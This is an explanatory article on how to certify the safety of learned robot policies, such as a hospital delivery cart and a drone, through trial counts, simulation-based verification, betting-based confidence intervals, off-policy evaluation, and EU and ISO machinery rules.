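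A policy that completes 30 runs without failing could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies of robot policies use only 20 to 40 real trials. A hospital that accepts at most one collision in 10,000 runs would need about 30,000 runs without a collision, which would take a delivery cart 300 days at 100 runs a day.

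Three hundred runs past the same parked bed on one dry afternoon are hardly independent, and they don't test the cart on wet floors. Repeating the test after a failure can also mislead engineers. Suppose they retrain the cart after every collision and restart the count. Each unsafe version has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten unsafe versions passes could be as high as 40%.

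### Statistical verification in simulation

*Statistical verification* applies the same counting argument to simulated runs, which are far quicker to collect than real ones. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) made it part of training for two systems, a cart that balances a pole and a four-rotor drone.

One algorithm begins with a small operating region in which a simple controller is provably safe if a linear model of the dynamics is correct. It then trains a neural policy on scenarios from this region, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. A verifier tests the policy on new scenarios drawn at random. If the policy breaks a safety limit or earns too little reward in any of them, the algorithm adds that scenario to the training set and resumes training. Once a policy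 passes, the algorithm enlarges the region along one axis and repeats the process, until it can't find a policy that passes in a larger region.

The final policy comes with a certificate. With confidence of at least 1−δ,

$$\Pr_{(s_0,w)\sim\rho}\big[\text{a safety violation, or a reward below the minimum}\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where s₀ is the starting state, w is the sequence of disturbances and ρ is the distribution from which the verifier draws them. The team set both ε and δ to 1%. A simple test at that level would need 459 scenarios in a row without a failure.

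The verified region had 6.14 times the volume of the mathematically certified one for the cart and pole, and 224.04 times the volume for the drone. The drone's ratio is larger because its state has twelve dimensions, while the cart's has four. Both ratios correspond to a region about 57% wider in each direction, on average.

Four versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm were trained for comparison, all with domain randomization and three with added measures for safety or stability. All four converged to similar rewards in training, but none of the resulting policies passed verification. They broke the safety limits in 3 to 20% of the cart's scenarios and 5 to 54% of the drone's. However, the new method had far more computing power. It used 1,000 processor cores for about 14 hours on the drone, while each comparison policy had a single core for about 10 hours.

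The verified policies also worked on real hardware, with and without a powerful fan blowing at the machine. On the drone, they completed the course in the fan's wind, while the mathematically certified controller failed. The smoother verified policy had trained with random noise in its observations and actions, but not with wind. Curcio and colleagues report tracking errors and completion times for these flights but no failure rate, so the hardware tests can't confirm the 1% figure.

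Policies from the first stage of training did worse, although they had passed verification on the small initial region. One failed to stabilise the cart and pole, and neither of the two drone policies completed its course in the more detailed Gazebo simulator. The team concludes that a large verified region is essential for transfer. The tests may have taken these policies outside their small regions, but the failures also suggest that a certificate from one simulator may not hold in another.

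The certificate also depends on how the verifier samples starting states. It draws them evenly from the region, and in twelve dimensions almost all of the region's volume lies near the edge. The inner half, measured from the centre outwards, contains only 0.02% of the volume, so a policy could fail on every run that started there and still satisfy the 1% limit. This matters little for the drone, because flights that start near the edge pass through the middle on their way to the target. But a robot whose real starting states cluster in one corner of its region could fail far more than 1% of the time.

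Kim and colleagues, in their survey of robot manipulation, class such results as statistical evidence, which stops being valid outside its stated assumptions.

### Adding simulated runs to a few real ones

Some methods use simulation to get more out of real trials instead of replacing them. In SureSim, the method of Badithela and colleagues, engineers run some trials twice, once in reality and once in a matching simulation. The differences show how far the simulator is off, and engineers use them to correct a much larger set of simulated runs. In its simplest form, the estimate is

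$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f_i\big)$$

The first term is the average score of N simulated runs. The second is the average of the real score y minus the simulated score f in n matched trials. Suppose the cart completes 90% of 2,000 simulated deliveries. In 60 matched trials, it completes 54 in simulation and 48 in reality. The second term is then minus 10 percentage points, so the estimated real completion rate is 80%.

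The gain from adding simulated runs depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. The differences between real and simulated scores must vary less from trial to trial than the real scores do, or the correction adds more uncertainty than the simulated runs remove. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, the correlation between them must exceed 0.5. The researchers tested this with a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen objects. SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25% where the correlation was 0.72 or 0.59, but not where it was about −0.05. This is discouraging for safety, because in Peng and colleagues' robot-arm tests the simulated violation rates hardly tracked the real ones.

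*X4Val* (2026) replaces the simulated half of each pair with a neural network's prediction. According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026), X4Val's guarantee holds only for large samples, which robot testers seldom have.

Chen and Weng's own method needs no matched trials. It treats each possible value m of the real average score as a claim to bet against. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each real trial, bets that the score will land above or below m. After trial t the gambler has

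$$M_t(m)=M_{t-1}(m)\,\big[1+\lambda_t(m)\,(y_t-m)\big]$$

where y_t is the real score, between 0 and 1, and λ_t is the stake, which is negative for a bet on a low score. If m is the true average, every bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Engineers can therefore rule out each m for which it does reach 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. They may look at the interval after every trial and stop whenever they like, which would invalidate many traditional tests.

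Simulators only help to set the stakes. Each one predicts the average score and its spread, and the method gives more weight to those that have predicted the real results best so far. A bad simulator leads to bad bets and a wider interval, but it can't make the interval invalid. Chen and Weng's *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) gives a short proof, which relies on the fact that a fair bet has an average gain of zero whatever the stake, as long as the gambler sets the stake before seeing the result. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) had already used simulators in this way to set stakes, but it produced a single estimate without an interval.

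Across synthetic data and tests of three real robots, the intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. They were 32% narrower with at most 30 trials and 10% narrower with at most ten. In two of the robot tests, the "simulators" were generic probability distributions that did not model the robot.

None of this reduces the 300-run requirement. The largest permitted bet against a failure rate of 1% multiplies the gambler's money by 1/0.99 after each clean run, so it takes 299 clean runs to reach 20 times the starting amount. No method whose guarantee holds for every possible simulator can do better at this confidence level, because a policy that fails 1% of the time has more than a 5% chance of completing fewer runs without a failure. The savings come when scores are graded or when failures are common enough to measure.

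### Judging a new policy by an old policy's data

All the methods so far that use real trials require the new policy to act in the real world before anyone knows whether it is safe. Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, avoids this if a safe policy is already in use. It is a form of *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data that one policy collected to estimate how another would behave.

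Suppose that at one doorway the hospital's existing cart passes on the left half the time and on the right half the time. In 100 runs, two of the 50 left-hand passes end in a collision, and none of the right-hand passes do. The hospital is considering a new policy that would pass on the left 80% of the time. It can estimate the new policy's collision rate without running it by counting each left-hand run 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each right-hand run 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. The estimated rate is 2 × 1.6/100, or 3.2%.

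This technique is called *importance weighting*. For a task with many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios up to each step:

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad J_C(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\rho_{0:t}\,c_t\Big]$$

Here π is the existing policy, π̃ is the candidate and J_C is the candidate's expected total cost in the real environment. The average is over runs of the existing policy. The real dynamics are the same for both policies, so they cancel out of the weights, and engineers don't need to model the wet floor or the nurses. They train the candidate in a simulator, but the estimate doesn't use the simulator. Simulator errors therefore can't make an unsafe candidate look safe, though a poor simulator produces more candidates that fail the test.

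The existing policy must have some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. If the old cart always brakes a metre before a bed, its data can't show what happens when a cart brakes later. Many conventional controllers always respond to the same situation in the same way, so engineers would first have to add some randomness, which is itself risky.

### Why long tasks are hard

Small differences between two policies multiply at each step of a run. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the existing policy to take each recorded action, a 50-step run gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. That run then counts as much as 117 runs with a weight of 1, and one collision in it can dominate the estimate.

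Suppose the ratio at each step is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9, so the average weight stays at exactly 1. After 1,000 steps, a typical run has a weight of about 0.007, and a few rare runs have weights in the thousands or more. An estimate from a few hundred runs will probably miss those rare runs and be far too low.

Dejavu deals with this in two ways. It penalises the candidate during training for differing from the existing policy, which keeps the ratios close to 1. It also caps the weight. From each real run of H steps, it calculates

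$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\min(\rho_{0:t},\rho_{\max})\,c_t$$

In the experiments the cap, ρ_max, was about 2.7. The gambler's method then turns the values of X from n runs into an upper limit on their true average, U_n. The candidate may replace the existing policy if

$$U_n+\frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\le d$$

where d is the cost limit and the fraction allows for any cost after step H. Engineers can check the condition as data arrive and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

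Even so, the test needs a lot of data. Tangri and Calliess prove that the average number of real runs before a candidate passes is at least

$$2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\cdot\frac{\Gamma}{s}$$

Here α_k is the permitted error for this test, s is the candidate's margin below the cost limit, and Γ is the distance from the limit to the largest value X can take. In the running-robot task, the limit was 5 and X could reach about 272. At the first test's permitted error of about 1.9%, a candidate with a cost of 2.5 would need at least 850 runs on average, and one with zero cost would still need about 420.

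Strict limits require much more data. Suppose a hospital permits one collision in 10,000 runs and a run can have at most one. By the same formula, even a cart that never collides would need at least 216,000 runs of the old policy's data, or nearly six years at 100 runs a day. Plain trials of the new policy would need about 30,000 runs at 95% confidence, but patients would share the corridor with an untested policy.

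### One error budget for unlimited updates

An earlier approach, *high-confidence policy improvement*, introduced by Thomas and colleagues in 2015, also tests a candidate policy on data collected by an existing one before deploying it. Each test has a small chance of approving an unsafe policy, so the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of updates.

Dejavu fixes the total permitted error, α, in advance and divides it into ever smaller shares:

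$$\alpha\left(\frac12+\frac16+\frac1{12}+\frac1{20}+\cdots\right)=\alpha$$

Each share of the error allowance covers all the tests against one existing policy. When a candidate passes and replaces that policy, the next round of tests receives a new share plus the allowance of the test that was just passed. Reusing that allowance is valid because if the promoted candidate is safe, the test made no error, and if it is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and a later mistake can't make it fail again.

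When a candidate fails, engineers can test the next one on the same data, provided that they did not use those data to train or choose it. The result is a single guarantee for the whole sequence:

$$\Pr\big(\text{any policy ever deployed has } J_C>d\big)\le\alpha_0+\alpha$$

where α₀ is the chance that the original policy was unsafe. In the experiments α₀ was 2.5% and α was 7.5%, so the permitted chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was 10%.

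### Three benchmarks and a broken assumption

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on the three tasks they used for SPiDR. They again used a second simulation in place of the real world, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

| | Running robot | Navigation | Icy lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step has a cost of 1 if the agent is | Faster than 3.21 m/s | In a hazard or against a wall | On an icy tile |
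| Cost limit | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Main mismatch in the stand-in for reality | Motors respond 10–30% more strongly | The same, and one step late | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% |
| Average weight left after capping | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Average "real" steps used by Dejavu | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |

Dejavu met its safety guarantee in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but hardly improved on the original policy. It trained its candidate policies on a fifth of the real data and tested them on the rest, whereas Dejavu trained in simulation and kept all of its real data for testing.

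Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, earned the most reward. It learns directly in the target environment and bounds how far each update can exceed the cost limit, but it often deployed policies over that limit. Dejavu and SPiDR both stayed safe, but the comparison between them is uneven in both directions. SPiDR's training used no data from the target environment, while Dejavu's tests used a great deal, but the researchers did not count the trials used to tune SPiDR's penalty.

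Twenty seeds are too few to confirm a 10% guarantee, because even if none had deployed an unsafe policy, the true rate of unsafe deployments could be as high as 14%.

A larger problem is that the average weights in the table contradict an assumption of the proof. Capping a weight lowers the estimated cost, which can make a policy look safer than it is, so the proof assumes that no weight ever exceeds the cap. If that were true, the average would be exactly 1, but it was below 1 in all three tasks. For the running robot, a fifth of the weight was missing. If the same fraction were missing at every step, the true cost could in theory be 20 higher than the estimate, against a limit of 5. The real error was probably far smaller, because most steps of a nearly safe policy have zero cost. Separate test runs also supported the safety result, but the formal guarantee does not strictly cover these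 experiments. A higher cap would remove less weight, but it would also increase the range of X and therefore require more data.

### What Dejavu takes for granted

Dejavu needs a safe policy to start from. Engineers can verify that policy from its own real runs, but then someone has to run it before it is certified. For the hospital cart, a slow, simple controller might work, with a porter walking alongside until it has completed enough runs to be certified.

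The guarantee also assumes that real dynamics stay the same and that runs are independent, with starting situations drawn from one fixed distribution. Data from a ward in a quiet summer may not describe the same ward during a winter flu outbreak. The old data can't show how nurses would react to a new cart that yields less often than they are used to. Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics, and systems that run continuously without resets, to future work.

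J_C is an expected cost, so a candidate policy can pass even if it causes a rare disaster. A hospital could set a separate limit for serious injuries, but that limit would have to be very low, and lower limits require more data.

### What robot safety rules ask for

In the European Union, manufacturers must show that a machine meets the essential health and safety requirements before they attach the CE marking, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. There is no transition period, and manufacturers must follow the older Machinery Directive until the day before, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety.

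The Regulation addresses machine learning mainly where it performs a safety function. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* says the list also covers machines with such systems built in, and interprets the wording as including AI-based safety systems even though it never mentions AI.

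This rule would probably cover a learned shield that decides when the hospital cart must brake, but probably not a learned policy that only steers while a conventional laser scanner stops the cart. "Self-evolving" clearly describes a shield that keeps learning after sale. The term fits less naturally for a network that its makers have frozen, although the Law Society's broad reading seems to include one.

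The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the Regulation defines "substantial modification" and will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. A hospital that updated its cart's policy every month would have to determine whether each update was a substantial modification.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes more detailed technical rules. Its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has a 2025 edition in two parts, one for the robots and one for their integration into a workplace. The standard does not set a statistical test for a learned policy. It also omits the risks of robots moving from place to place, according to a proposal for a new standard published by MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology.

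That proposal led to ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that must actively balance, including those with legs. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, not yet a finished standard. Work on a European version began on 9 January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN.

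The draft's published scope defines these robots by how they stay upright and where they work, and does not distinguish between learned and hand-written controllers. It covers only industrial environments, which a companion ISO draft for other mobile robots defines as workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access. By that definition, neither standard would cover the amusement parks and museums where humanoids have kicked children, or a hospital corridor open to visitors.

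BAuA expects harmonised standards to make the Regulation's general requirements specific. The most relevant standard for a balancing robot with a learned controller is still a draft, so the robot's maker and the assessor have no agreed minimum number of trials or set of test conditions.
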